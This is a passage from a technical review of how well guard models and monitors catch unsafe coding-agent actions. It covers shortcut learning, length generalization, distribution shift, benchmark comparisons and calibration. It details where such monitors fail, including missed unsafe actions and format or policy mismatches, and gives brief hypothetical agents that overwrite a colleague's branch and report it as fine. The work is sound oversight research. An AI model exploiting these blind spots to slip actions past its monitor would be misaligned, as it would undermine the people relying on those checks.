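The researchers tested the method on DistilBERT and GPT-2 models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Measuring how often a Transformer and a simple model disagree doesn't require labels, so an operator with many unlabelled agent logs could in principle use the method for a guard model. If the simple model's error were at most 6% and the two disagreed on at most 3% of actions, the guard model's error would be at most 9%. However, it is difficult to find a simple model that judges actions well. One that ignored the user's instructions would disagree often with a good guard model or share a bad one's mistakes, and either would raise the bound.

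### Which rules does training prefer?

A large network can memorize random labels, so many settings of its weights fit the training examples and still fail on new ones. Whether the trained network generalizes well depends on inductive bias, which is the tendency of training to favor some settings over others that fit the examples equally well.

One measure of a rule is its sensitivity, the number of single changes to the input that would reverse the verdict. Let $x$ be a string of $n$ entries, each with two possible values, and let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the same string with entry $i$ changed. The average sensitivity of a rule $f$ is

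$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{\,i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}.$$

Changing any one entry reverses parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, or 100 for a record of 100 entries. A rule that blocks an action if one particular position contains the word "force" depends only on that entry, so its average sensitivity is 1 however long the record is. Majority has an average sensitivity proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

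Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if a Transformer computes a rule whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length $n$, then for long enough inputs even a tiny random change to its weights substantially changes its outputs. Weights that compute such a rule sit in a narrow dip in the training error. Gradient-based training, which moves the weights in small steps towards lower error, has difficulty finding this dip.

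The fragility comes from how attention averages. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ entries, one toggle changes the average by only about $1/n$. Layer normalization, a step that rescales the vector at each position, can magnify this difference, but the magnification has to increase with $n$, and small changes in the weights disrupt it. This helps explain why the small networks in the previous section failed to learn parity even though a Transformer can express it.

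The experiments support the theory. Fragility for parity increased steadily as the training strings lengthened from 4 to 30 entries. For majority and for a rule that copies the first entry, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased with length. When a network output the parity so far after each entry, fragility stayed low even at a length of about 300, because the sensitivity of each step doesn't grow with input length.

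Hahn and Rofin also tested how networks handle cases missing from the training data. They assigned random yes-or-no answers to all 1,024 ten-bit strings and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The networks filled in the remaining answers with a rule that had lower average sensitivity than the original random assignment, and the effect was stronger with fewer training examples.

This preference could lead a monitor to rely on surface cues. Suppose a repository has two branches, "main" and "test", and a force-push is safe only if it targets the branch that the user named. Changing either the target or the user's choice reverses the correct verdict, so the rule has an average sensitivity of 2. The simpler rule "block every force-push to main" has an average sensitivity of 1. If users in the training data nearly always name "test", the two rules agree on nearly every example. But when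 a user names "main", a monitor that learned the simpler rule would block the push the user wanted and let the agent overwrite "test".

That last step is an inference from the theory, not a finding about monitors. The theorem concerns sensitivity that grows with input length, so it doesn't establish that training prefers a sensitivity of 1 to 2. Hahn and Rofin also caution that their results alone imply nothing about generalization on real data, where a preference for low sensitivity isn't always beneficial. That preference could sometimes help a monitor, for example by making it ignore irrelevant changes such as a different file name or a rephrased request.

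Training data can also rule out a shortcut. With enough examples in which the user names "main", the simpler rule no longer fits the data. StepGuard includes harmless tasks built around the same tools as its unsafe ones for this purpose. Such examples rule out only the shortcuts that the designers anticipated.

### From short trajectories to long ones

Agents can work for hours, but long trajectories are expensive to label. A monitor trained mostly on short ones therefore needs length generalization, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. A held-out test of short trajectories can't show that the monitor has this ability.

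Huang and colleagues developed the main theoretical framework for this problem in a 2025 paper. It describes a "limit transformer", an idealized network with unlimited context. The vectors that mark positions repeat with a fixed period, and any other effect of position on attention depends only on the distance between tokens and stops beyond a fixed range. Without such restrictions, the network could behave arbitrarily at positions absent from training. Huang and colleagues proved that, once training inputs are long enough, an idealized learner generalizes to all lengths on tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section. The proof does not establish how long those inputs must be.

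Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated such a length for networks with one layer. If two of these networks agree to within an error $\varepsilon$ on all inputs up to length $N$, they agree to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ on all longer ones. The length $N$ that this requires is at most proportional to the larger of two numbers:

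$$N_1 = 2^{p/\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad N_2 = \frac{|\Sigma|^6\,\tau^2\,\Delta^7\,L^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention logit and a lower one, $L$ reflects the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the position vectors, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, and $\tau$ is the range of the position effects. The proof replaces a long input with a shorter one that has nearly the same proportions of each token. A head that averages gives the same result for 3,000 toggles among 10,000 entries as for 30 among 100. If each network gives the same output on the short input as on the long one, and the two networks agree on the short input, they must also agree on the long one.

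For a real monitor, the bound gives impractically long training inputs. SEALGuard's vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, and the bound raises vocabulary size to the sixth power, which gives about $10^{31}$ even if every other quantity in the fraction is 1. Because this is an upper bound, much shorter training inputs may be enough. The bound is still useful for identifying what makes length generalization harder, such as a larger vocabulary or larger weights. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer networks, using different assumptions about precision.

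*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable formula can give the required training length for deeper networks. The result holds for C-RASP programs with as few as two layers, and therefore for Transformers whose attention uses more precise numbers on longer inputs. If a formula gave a sufficient training length for every program size, a computer could decide whether any two programs always agree by comparing them on every string up to that length. But the paper shows how to turn equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, so this procedure would also decide whether any such equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can do this. The required training length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of the program's size.

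Real computers use a fixed number of bits, and the same paper gives a more favourable result for Transformers with fixed precision: a training length that grows exponentially with the size of the program is always enough, though some programs need that much. Both results assume that the learner receives every string up to the given length and fits all of them perfectly, which is far more data than any developer can provide. Both also describe the worst case, so a particular safety rule may need a much shorter training length. For example, Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models trained on 15-digit additions could not add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million or 3 billion parameters, while training on 30-digit additions generalised to 60 digits.

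Developers with a limited labelling budget have to choose between many short trajectories and fewer long ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study this choice for fixed-precision Transformers without position vectors. They calculate a length $C$ such that any two of these networks that agree on all strings up to length $C$ must agree on every string. Their training examples are random strings over an alphabet of $s$ symbols. If the strings are shorter than $C$, the theory gives no guarantee for longer ones, however many examples there are. At length $C$, the required number of examples is proportional to $s^C$, because few random strings reveal the behaviour that matters. Lengthening the strings to $sC$ reduces that number by a factor of at least $s^C/2$. With four symbols and $C = 10$, lengthening the strings from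 10 to 40 symbols reduces it by a factor of more than 500,000.

Experiments with small networks showed the same pattern. The researchers tested the networks on strings five times as long as those in training, on tasks such as checking whether every symbol in an alphabet had appeared. Longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of examples needed. However, the experiments include only networks that fitted their training data perfectly, and agent logs, unlike the strings tested, are not random. The bounds also contain constants too large for realistic estimates about a specific model. The results suggest, but don't prove, that developers should label some very long trajectories even if this means fewer examples in total.

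### Attention dilution

A long trajectory can also weaken a monitor's access to a single important token, for example the word "never" in "never force-push to main". The softmax in an attention head has to divide a total weight of 1 among all the tokens it can attend to. Suppose the important token's logit is 8 higher than those of $m$ other tokens, which all have the same logit. Its weight is then

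$$\alpha = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + m}.$$

Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the token gets about 75% of the attention among 1,000 others but only about 3% among 100,000. Its share falls only because there are more other tokens.

To keep 75% of the attention among 100,000 other tokens, the token would need a lead of about 12.6. The lead it needs grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$, so Huang and colleagues' limit transformers multiply their attention logits by $\log n$, a factor the standard attention formula lacks. Izzo and colleagues note that without this factor, if the weights are bounded and the arithmetic is exact, the influence of any fixed number of recent tokens fades to zero as the input grows.

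Despite this calculation, a monitor with a long context may still detect the word. A trained head may give the token a lead of 15, which is enough for the token to get about 97% of the attention among 100,000 others. Several heads can find the same token, and later layers can amplify a weak signal. But a lead that was large enough for every trajectory in training may be too small for a longer one, and tests on short trajectories would not reveal this problem.

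### Equal test scores, different rules

Several rules can fit the training examples and perform equally well on a held-out test. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the training method don't determine which rule the model learns.

Two rules can agree on every short input and differ on longer ones. In one task family from Henry and colleagues, a network must decide whether a string contains at least $k$ alternating blocks of two letters. The rules for six and seven blocks agree on every string of up to five letters, because these strings are too short to contain six blocks. Perfect accuracy on them therefore can't show which rule the network has learned. Similarly, if a policy required a monitor to block a force-push after the sixth switch of a branch's protection, tests with at most five switches could not detect a monitor that blocks only after the seventh.

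Underspecification can occur even when inputs don't get longer. Suppose two monitors for force-pushes disagree on 0.5% of the actions in a test. Exactly one is wrong in each of these cases, so their test errors differ by at most 0.5 percentage points, less than the 1.2-point margin from 10,000 examples. The company then adopts a workflow in which users often authorize changes to "main", and the monitors disagree on 20% of actions. At least one is now wrong on at least 10% of actions. The company had no reason to prefer either monitor based on their similar test scores, and the original guarantee still holds for both because it covers only the old workflow.

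Developers can find some of these differences without labels by comparing several trained versions of a monitor. Where the versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so those cases can be labeled first. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since all the versions may have learned the same shortcut.

### The missing theorem

Even a tight bound on total error may not limit the false negative rate, which matters most for a veto. If 0.2% of actions were unsafe, a monitor that allowed every action would have a total error of only 0.2%, so it would satisfy a guarantee that total error is below 1% while missing every unsafe action. Developers could limit the false negative rate by applying the held-out bound to unsafe actions alone, but $n$ would then count only labelled unsafe actions, which are scarce.

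None of the theorems above links the training of a large pretrained monitor to its error on unsafe actions, and no other published theorem appears to do so. The bounds for classifiers come closest, but they assume that training and test examples are independent draws from one source. A working monitor violates this assumption because its verdicts affect which actions it judges next. For example, if it blocks an agent's force-push, the agent may try another command.

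## What happens when the actions differ from the training data?

Once a monitor is in use, agents get new tools, take on new tasks and work under new rules, so the monitor's error rate can be higher than it was on a held-out test. The effect of this distribution shift depends on what has changed.

### New inputs, new base rates and new rules

Let $x$ be everything the monitor reads about an action, and let $y$ be the correct label, safe or unsafe.

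Suppose a coding agent stops using the command line and calls a code-hosting service directly. A force-push used to appear in the trajectory as a line of shell text but is now a structured record with a field "force" set to "true". Overwriting a colleague's branch does as much harm as before, but the monitor's training data has no examples in this form. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the rule linking inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same.

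The base rate can also change on its own. Suppose the company switches to a more careful agent, and unsafe actions fall from 2% to 0.2% of all judged actions, but safe and unsafe actions each look the same as before. Under this label shift, the monitor's two error rates stay the same, but with the rates from the earlier base-rate example, the share of its blocks that are correct drops from 65% to 15%. The operator may want a different threshold but doesn't need to retrain the monitor.

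Finally, the company may redefine "unsafe". After an audit, it might require approval for every force-push, including pushes to an agent's own branch, which the old policy allowed. This is concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Text that used to be safe is now unsafe, so a monitor that learned the old rule perfectly lets every unapproved force-push to the agent's own branch through. A guard model that takes the policy as input has an advantage because it receives the amended version, but it still has to apply policy text that it never saw in training.

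A single decision can cause all of these changes. If a company lets its coding agent deploy software to customers, the agent gets new tools, dangerous actions may become more common, and commands that were harmless on a test server may need approval.

### A bound on the error after a change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, extended learning theory to this situation. Call the distribution of the training data the source $S$ and the distribution in use the target $T$. For any monitor $h$ from a set $H$ of possible monitors, the error on the target satisfies

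$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error on the source, which a held-out test can measure. The second is half the divergence between the two distributions. It equals the largest change, from source to target, in how often two monitors from $H$ disagree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| P_S(h \ne h') - P_T(h \ne h') \right|.$$

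The last term is the combined error of the best single rule for both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest combined error. By the same argument as in Bazinet and colleagues' bound, the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

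The two force-push monitors in the previous section disagreed on 0.5% of actions in the old workflow and on 20% in the new one, so half the divergence is at least 19.5 percentage points. If one of the monitors has a source error of 3%, the upper bound on its target error is at least 22.5% before adding $\lambda$.

An operator can estimate disagreement from unlabelled logs, but the estimate rarely helps for a large Transformer. If the network can distinguish new logs from old ones, which is easy when the format has changed, some setting of its weights may match a given monitor's verdict on every old action and reverse it on every new one. In that case, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The actual monitor may do far better than this worst-case bound.

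The term $\lambda$ is harder to estimate because it includes error on the target, which can't be measured without labels. Suppose pushes to agents' own branches make up 10% of actions both before and after the audit, and the monitor doesn't read the policy. Any fixed rule that blocks these pushes is wrong under the old policy, and one that allows them is wrong under the new policy, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%. If the audit had changed nothing, the logs could look the same and $\lambda$ could be zero. Old labels and new unlabelled logs therefore can't distinguish the two cases. An operator could distinguish them by labelling a random sample of new actions, but that sample would also measure the monitor's new error directly, making the bound unnecessary.

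### Recognizing unfamiliar actions

A monitor could avoid many of these errors if it recognized unfamiliar actions and deferred them to a person. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a learner can acquire this ability from labelled examples of the familiar distribution alone. The learner must classify familiar inputs and flag all others, and with enough training data its error must approach the lowest achievable, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

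Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone is impossible in general. One obstacle is that the two can overlap. For example, the same force-push command can appear word for word in a familiar workflow and in a new one. Whether the monitor should flag it depends on how often it comes from each, and the training data contain no information about the new workflow. Even without overlap, detection is impossible for common classes of neural network when the inputs can vary without limit. Their proofs that detection can be learned require restrictions, such as a finite set of possible inputs and a sufficiently flexible network. A monitor with a fixed context length has a finite set of possible inputs, but the set is far too large for this to help in practice.

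The theorems don't rule out detecting particular kinds of novelty. Ordinary software can compare each tool's name with a list of the tools in the training data and defer any action that uses an unlisted tool. This check would miss a familiar tool in an unfamiliar role, such as a backup command that an agent uses to move customer records.

The monitor's own score is a poor guide to whether an action resembles the training data. The score comes from a linear readout of the network's final vector, so it depends only on which side of the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" the vector falls and how far away it lies, not on how many training examples are nearby. Suppose that in training the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit ranged from −4 to 4, and a call to a new code-hosting service gives −9. The score is then about 0.0001, a more confident "safe" classification than any in training. Layer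 normalization limits the length of the vector and therefore the gap between the logits, but it doesn't make confidence depend on the amount of nearby training data.

### Chat guards on agent trajectories

Most experiments on this problem apply guard models built for chat to records of agents' actions, called trajectories. In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared such models with general-purpose models on three benchmarks. R-Judge contains trajectories from areas such as programming and household devices. ASSE-Safety covers unintended harm, such as harm from an agent's faulty reasoning. ATBench has 250 safe and 250 unsafe synthetic trajectories, averaging about nine turns. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe.

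The table shows recall on each benchmark. For ATBench, it also shows the false positive rate, calculated from the reported recall and precision (the share of blocks that are correct).

| Monitor | Kind | Recall, R-Judge | Recall, ASSE-Safety | Recall, ATBench | False positive rate, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 97.0% | 74.4% | 97.6% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 92.3% | 63.4% | 52.0% | 1% |
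| QwQ-32B | General | 83.9% | 47.8% | 28.0% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat guard | 46.4% | 24.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Chat guard | 56.4% | 27.8% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat guard | 5.5% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Chat guard | 1.0% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent guard | 98.0% | 77.3% | 95.6% | 10% |

Llama Guard 3 found 17 of the 250 unsafe trajectories in ATBench and raised no false alarms. ShieldGemma's recall stayed below 10% on all three benchmarks, including in its 27-billion-parameter version. With 250 unsafe examples, the held-out bound from the previous section gives a margin of about 8 percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.2 and AgentDoG on ATBench could therefore be chance, but the gap between either of them and the chat guards is too large to be chance.

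Some general models did poorly on ATBench. QwQ-32B missed 72% of the unsafe trajectories. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, caught 99.2% of them, but its accuracy was only 49.6% because it labeled almost everything unsafe.

The way ATBench was made also helps some of the models in the table. Its trajectories come from the same generation process as AgentDoG's training data but use different tools, so AgentDoG's result tests new tools more than new kinds of situation. GPT-5.2 was one of four models that voted on the labels, so its verdicts are not independent of the "correct" answers. All four models agreed on 273 of the 500 trajectories, and people checked only a fifth of those.

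### The wrong question

Liu and colleagues suggest that the chat guards do badly because they learned from short dialogues. The guards also had different instructions. The researchers prompted the general models and AgentDoG to look for unsafe actions anywhere in the trajectory, but they ran each chat guard with its official template. Llama Guard's template limits the assessment to the last message from the chosen role. Qwen3Guard's limits it to whether the assistant's last response contains prohibited content, in categories such as sexual content and self-harm. If an agent overwrites a colleague's branch and then writes "The branch is up to date", "safe" is a correct answer under Qwen3Guard's template but the wrong label for the trajectory.

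ShieldGemma had further disadvantages. Its context holds 8,192 tokens, too few for many of the trajectories, so Liu and colleagues divided them into segments of one message and the agent's response. They based the final label only on segments that began with a user's message, which excluded actions that followed a tool result. The prompt template they print is for judging whether the human's question violates a principle such as a ban on hate speech. ShieldGemma also doesn't answer "safe" or "unsafe", so they used a set of rules to convert its output to those labels. A recall of 1% under these conditions is weak evidence of whether the network could recognize a dangerous command.

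One comparison in the same study used an identical prompt for AgentDoG 4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the general model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 68.4% to 91.8% on R-Judge and from 60.9% to 80.4% on ASSE-Safety, neither of which came from AgentDoG's generation process. This is good evidence that training on agent trajectories helps with other agent trajectories. It doesn't show how much of the chat guards' failure comes from their training and how much from their templates.

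Researchers would have to run the same chat guard with both questions on the same complete trajectories to separate the two possible causes. They could also present the actions one at a time as the last message, which is closer to how a veto works. Llama Guard accepts custom policy categories, so a fair test would include one for destructive or unauthorized actions. If recall remained low, training would be the more likely cause.

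The distinction makes little difference to an operator who installs a chat guard with its default template, because the guard will miss unsafe actions either way. It does affect the remedy, since writing a new template takes far less work than training a new model.

### Learning to block, or learning what to block?

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on examples of violations by agents. The examples came from VERA, a framework that runs agents in a sandbox and uses a program to check whether the harm occurred. Fine-tuning raised recall from 46.8% to 90.3% and accuracy from 67% to 93% on the researchers' own benchmark.

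On R-Judge, a separate benchmark, recall alone overstates the transfer. Recall rose from 32.3% to 77.9%, but accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 61.7%. Together, the reported figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 10% to about 57%.

A monitor that blocks at random has equal recall and false positive rates, so the difference between the two is a simple measure of how well a monitor separates unsafe actions from safe ones. On these unfamiliar trajectories, the difference was about 22 percentage points before fine-tuning and 21 after. Fine-tuning made the guard block much more often but did not make it better at distinguishing unsafe actions from safe ones. Lowering the original model's blocking threshold might have had a similar effect.

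In the same paper, the agent guard AgentDoG had a recall of 74.2% but an accuracy of only 49% on the VERA benchmark. If these figures are correct, it flagged roughly nine in ten safe cases. Under distribution shift, a guard can therefore block too many safe actions as well as miss unsafe ones.

AgentDoG and VERA define "unsafe" differently, which may explain part of this result. AgentDoG was trained to label a trajectory unsafe if any step was unsafe, while VERA checks for harm that took effect. An agent that tries to delete a database and fails could be unsafe by AgentDoG's standard and safe by VERA's. The paper doesn't describe how the guards it tested were prompted or how labels were converted for them, so readers can't rule out other mismatches.

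### The same case in another format

A monitor can fail when the format is new, even if the danger is the same. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets in several formats: a user's prompt, an assistant's response, a conversation, a single-agent log and a multi-agent log. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) to recognize the same case in every format.

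Ordinary classification training doesn't require the network to represent two versions of a case in a similar way. The researchers therefore added a contrastive loss. For version $i$ of a case, let $z_i$ be a vector of length 1 computed from the network's final layer, $P(i)$ the other versions of the case with the same label, and $A(i)$ all the versions available for comparison. The loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

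where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors. The loss falls when versions of the same case have similar vectors and different cases have dissimilar ones.

The tests used agent logs in an unfamiliar format (ATBench) and two benchmarks that state the policies in the input (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). The reported score is F1, which combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ as $2pr/(p+r)$.

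| Monitor | F1, ATBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard without the contrastive loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard, a guard trained to detect policy violations, did best on PolicyGuardBench and almost completely failed on ATBench, which makes it a clear example of a monitor that is reliable only in its own format. UniGuard improved on all three benchmarks, and its F1 on ordinary chat benchmarks fell by only 0.35 points on average. The two versions of UniGuard in the table had the same training cases and the same task, so the difference between their results suggests that aligning the formats helped.

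The size of the improvement is harder to judge. If half the cases are unsafe, as in ATBench, a monitor that blocks everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. UniGuard and GPT-5.2 both scored slightly below that, so their F1 scores alone aren't enough to show that they separated safe cases from unsafe ones, though they didn't necessarily block everything. Pham and colleagues also limit their claim to the formats they studied, so it doesn't cover new tools or new kinds of danger.

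### Changing policies, longer records and other languages

When a company changes its rules, a monitor has to find the ones that apply before it can use them. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard that reads short descriptions of the available policies, retrieves the full text of those that seem relevant, and then judges the trajectory. During training, the researchers shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added irrelevant or invented ones, so the guard couldn't learn to pick a policy by its position or name.

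The guard's average F1 across six agent benchmarks was 88.2, compared with 85.8 for a version trained without policy selection. As its library grew from 10 to 50 policies, the guard retrieved the reference policy slightly less often (97.1% of cases instead of 99.4%), but its average F1 rose from 86.1 to 87.9. On two of the benchmarks, F1 was several points lower with 10 policies than with 30, possibly because the smaller library lacked rules the guard needed.

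Jiang and colleagues assume that the library contains a suitable policy. The experiments therefore don't cover cases where a company has changed its practice but hasn't yet written down the new rule. They also don't isolate concept shift, which would require testing the same trajectories under policies that reverse the correct verdict.

Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks contain many unsafe cases, which inflates the F1 scores. All 2,653 cases in AgentHazard are unsafe, so a monitor that blocked everything would score 100 there. Across the six benchmarks, that monitor would average 79.8, about the same as AgentDoG, whose 79.7 was the best average among the earlier guards. Jiang and colleagues' guard averaged higher, as did the general model Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 84.2. On OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real browsers, shells and file systems, blocking everything would score 79.1, but no monitor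 in the study scored above 73. The final stage of training lowered their guard's score on that benchmark from 72.2 to 62.8.

Longer trajectories may also cause errors. R-Judge records average about five turns, and ATBench's about nine. From R-Judge to ATBench, Llama Guard 3's recall dropped from 46.4% to 6.8% and QwQ-32B's from 83.9% to 28.0%, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. The benchmarks also differ in their tools and types of harm, so these drops can't be attributed to length alone. A controlled test would add harmless steps to the same trajectory and leave the unsafe action unchanged.

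A monitor can also become less reliable when the language changes. *SEALGuard* reports that Llama Guard stops a smaller share of unsafe prompts in Southeast Asian languages than in English. That result concerns chat, but agents could have a related problem. A force-push command is the same whatever language the user speaks, but the instruction that authorizes or forbids it may be in Thai.

### How far the studies disagree

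Different studies give very different scores to what appears to be the same monitor on the same benchmark. The table shows F1.

| Monitor and benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Feng, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard on R-Judge | 9.0 | – | 38.3 (4B), 49.7 (8B) | 45.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B on R-Judge | 2.0 | – | 51.5 | – |
| Qwen3Guard on ATBench | 19.5 | 8.3 (4B) | 58.3 (4B) | – |
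| AgentDoG 4B on ATBench | 93.0 | 71.1 | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5.2 on ATBench | 90.7 | 66.5 | – | – |

Some of the variation may come from different versions of the data. Liu and colleagues used 500 ATBench trajectories and Jiang and colleagues used 1,000. Two of the studies also omit the size of the Qwen3Guard model used. But ShieldGemma 9B's score on R-Judge differs between studies by a factor of 25, which suggests that how researchers present trajectories and convert outputs has a large effect.

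The R-Judge scores that Feng, Lin and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 look like a copying error. They list an accuracy of 53.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 69.5. Liu and colleagues give exactly these figures for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, and report a recall of 46.4% for Llama Guard 3.

None of the four studies fully separates the effect of unfamiliar data from the effect of asking the monitor an unsuitable question. Jiang and colleagues come closest among the comparisons of different kinds of monitor. They gave every monitor the same trajectories, and gave the same policies to every guard that reads policies, but the chat guards still used their own templates. Chat guards do worse than strong general models or agent guards in all the studies that compare them on agent trajectories, but the size of the gap is not well established.

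### Hand-written rules and general judges

Hand-written rules are a useful comparison because it is clear what they respond to. In *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a set of deterministic rules recognizes dangerous patterns in commands and other tool calls. The rules were 95.4% accurate on 630 actions of a familiar kind, but only 48.1% accurate on a held-out set of realistic actions, which a second person labelled independently. Four general language models from two providers, acting as judges, scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same held-out actions.

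Yang then added rules for cloud services and software deployment. Overall accuracy rose to 56%, and accuracy on cloud access and secrets rose from 40% to 70%. In three categories where the danger depends on purpose or context, accuracy stayed at 29% for databases, 59% for system monitoring and 50% for software packages, compared with 86%, 78% and 80% for a strong judge. A third rule set, tuned directly on the data, also failed to transfer, with an accuracy of 47.6%.

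These results support the idea that surface patterns work on familiar actions and fail on new ones. They don't establish a general 36-point advantage for judges, because the held-out set consists mainly of the cases that are hardest for rules. A stream of ordinary commands with a few recognizable disasters would favour the rules more. The study has a single author and uses curated actions instead of live traffic.

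It also doesn't show that a judge should replace the rules. In an earlier version of the system, consulting a judge on every action the rules had not blocked raised the false positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. The newer version lets the judge raise a verdict's severity only when the judge is confident. On the 630 familiar actions, this combination of rules and judge cut the false negative rate from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false positive rate at 2.1%.

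### Could broader training close the gap?

Broad training gives some reason for optimism, because an action that is unfamiliar to one monitor may be familiar to another that has seen more. Pretraining exposes general models to shell commands, database queries and many kinds of written instruction, so a new tool may differ from those in the training data only in name. Fine-tuning on many formats and tools adds to this exposure. In terms of the Ben-David bound, broader data can bring the source closer to the target, and including a policy in the input can reduce $\lambda$ by letting a single rule give different verdicts under different policies.

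Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved on two outside benchmarks after training on agent trajectories. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without any guard training, reached 77.6% accuracy on ASSE-Safety, compared with 60.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model given the same prompt. The largest models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so current judges may do better.

Other results suggest that the gap shifts from one benchmark to another instead of closing. GPT-5.2 still missed about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories in ASSE-Safety. AgentDoG generalized well to R-Judge but apparently blocked most safe cases in VERA. The low scores on OpenAgentSafety are especially relevant because its agents use real tools, while much of the training data for agent guards is synthetic.

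A convincing demonstration would use agents and tools released after the monitor's training ended. People would label the actions under a written policy, without votes from the models under test. Every monitor would get the same question and the same complete record, and would keep the threshold chosen on familiar data. The researchers would separately report recall and the false positive rate for familiar actions and for new ones.

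The test would need many unsafe actions, because the held-out bound gives a margin of about 4 percentage points on the false negative rate with 1,000 independent examples and about 8 with 250. If both error rates stayed within such margins across several new sets of tools, that would be strong evidence that broader training had closed the gap for new tools. The gap could still reappear under a new company policy.

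## Do a monitor's probabilities match how often it is right?

A veto depends on the score a monitor gives a single action, so an error rate averaged over all its verdicts is not enough to guide one. If the monitor in the force-push example is calibrated, an operator can treat its score of 0.20 as a one-in-five risk and weigh that against the disruption of interrupting the agent. If half of the actions with that score are unsafe, the score is misleading, even if the monitor did well on a test that counted only right and wrong verdicts.

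### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration through a monitor's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.20 gives the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.80. A calibrated monitor is right in 80% of the verdicts that have this confidence, and the same holds at every other level. If $\hat{y}$ is the verdict, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{p}$ the confidence, then

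$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

Few verdicts share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins, for example one for each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

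Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. The monitor is overconfident only in its high-confidence verdicts.

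Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a monitor judges 50 file reads and 50 force-pushes with a confidence of 0.95, and gets all the file reads but only 45 of the force-pushes right, its accuracy in that bin is 95%. The ECE is then zero, although the monitor is overconfident about force-pushes.

### Calibration, ranking and accuracy

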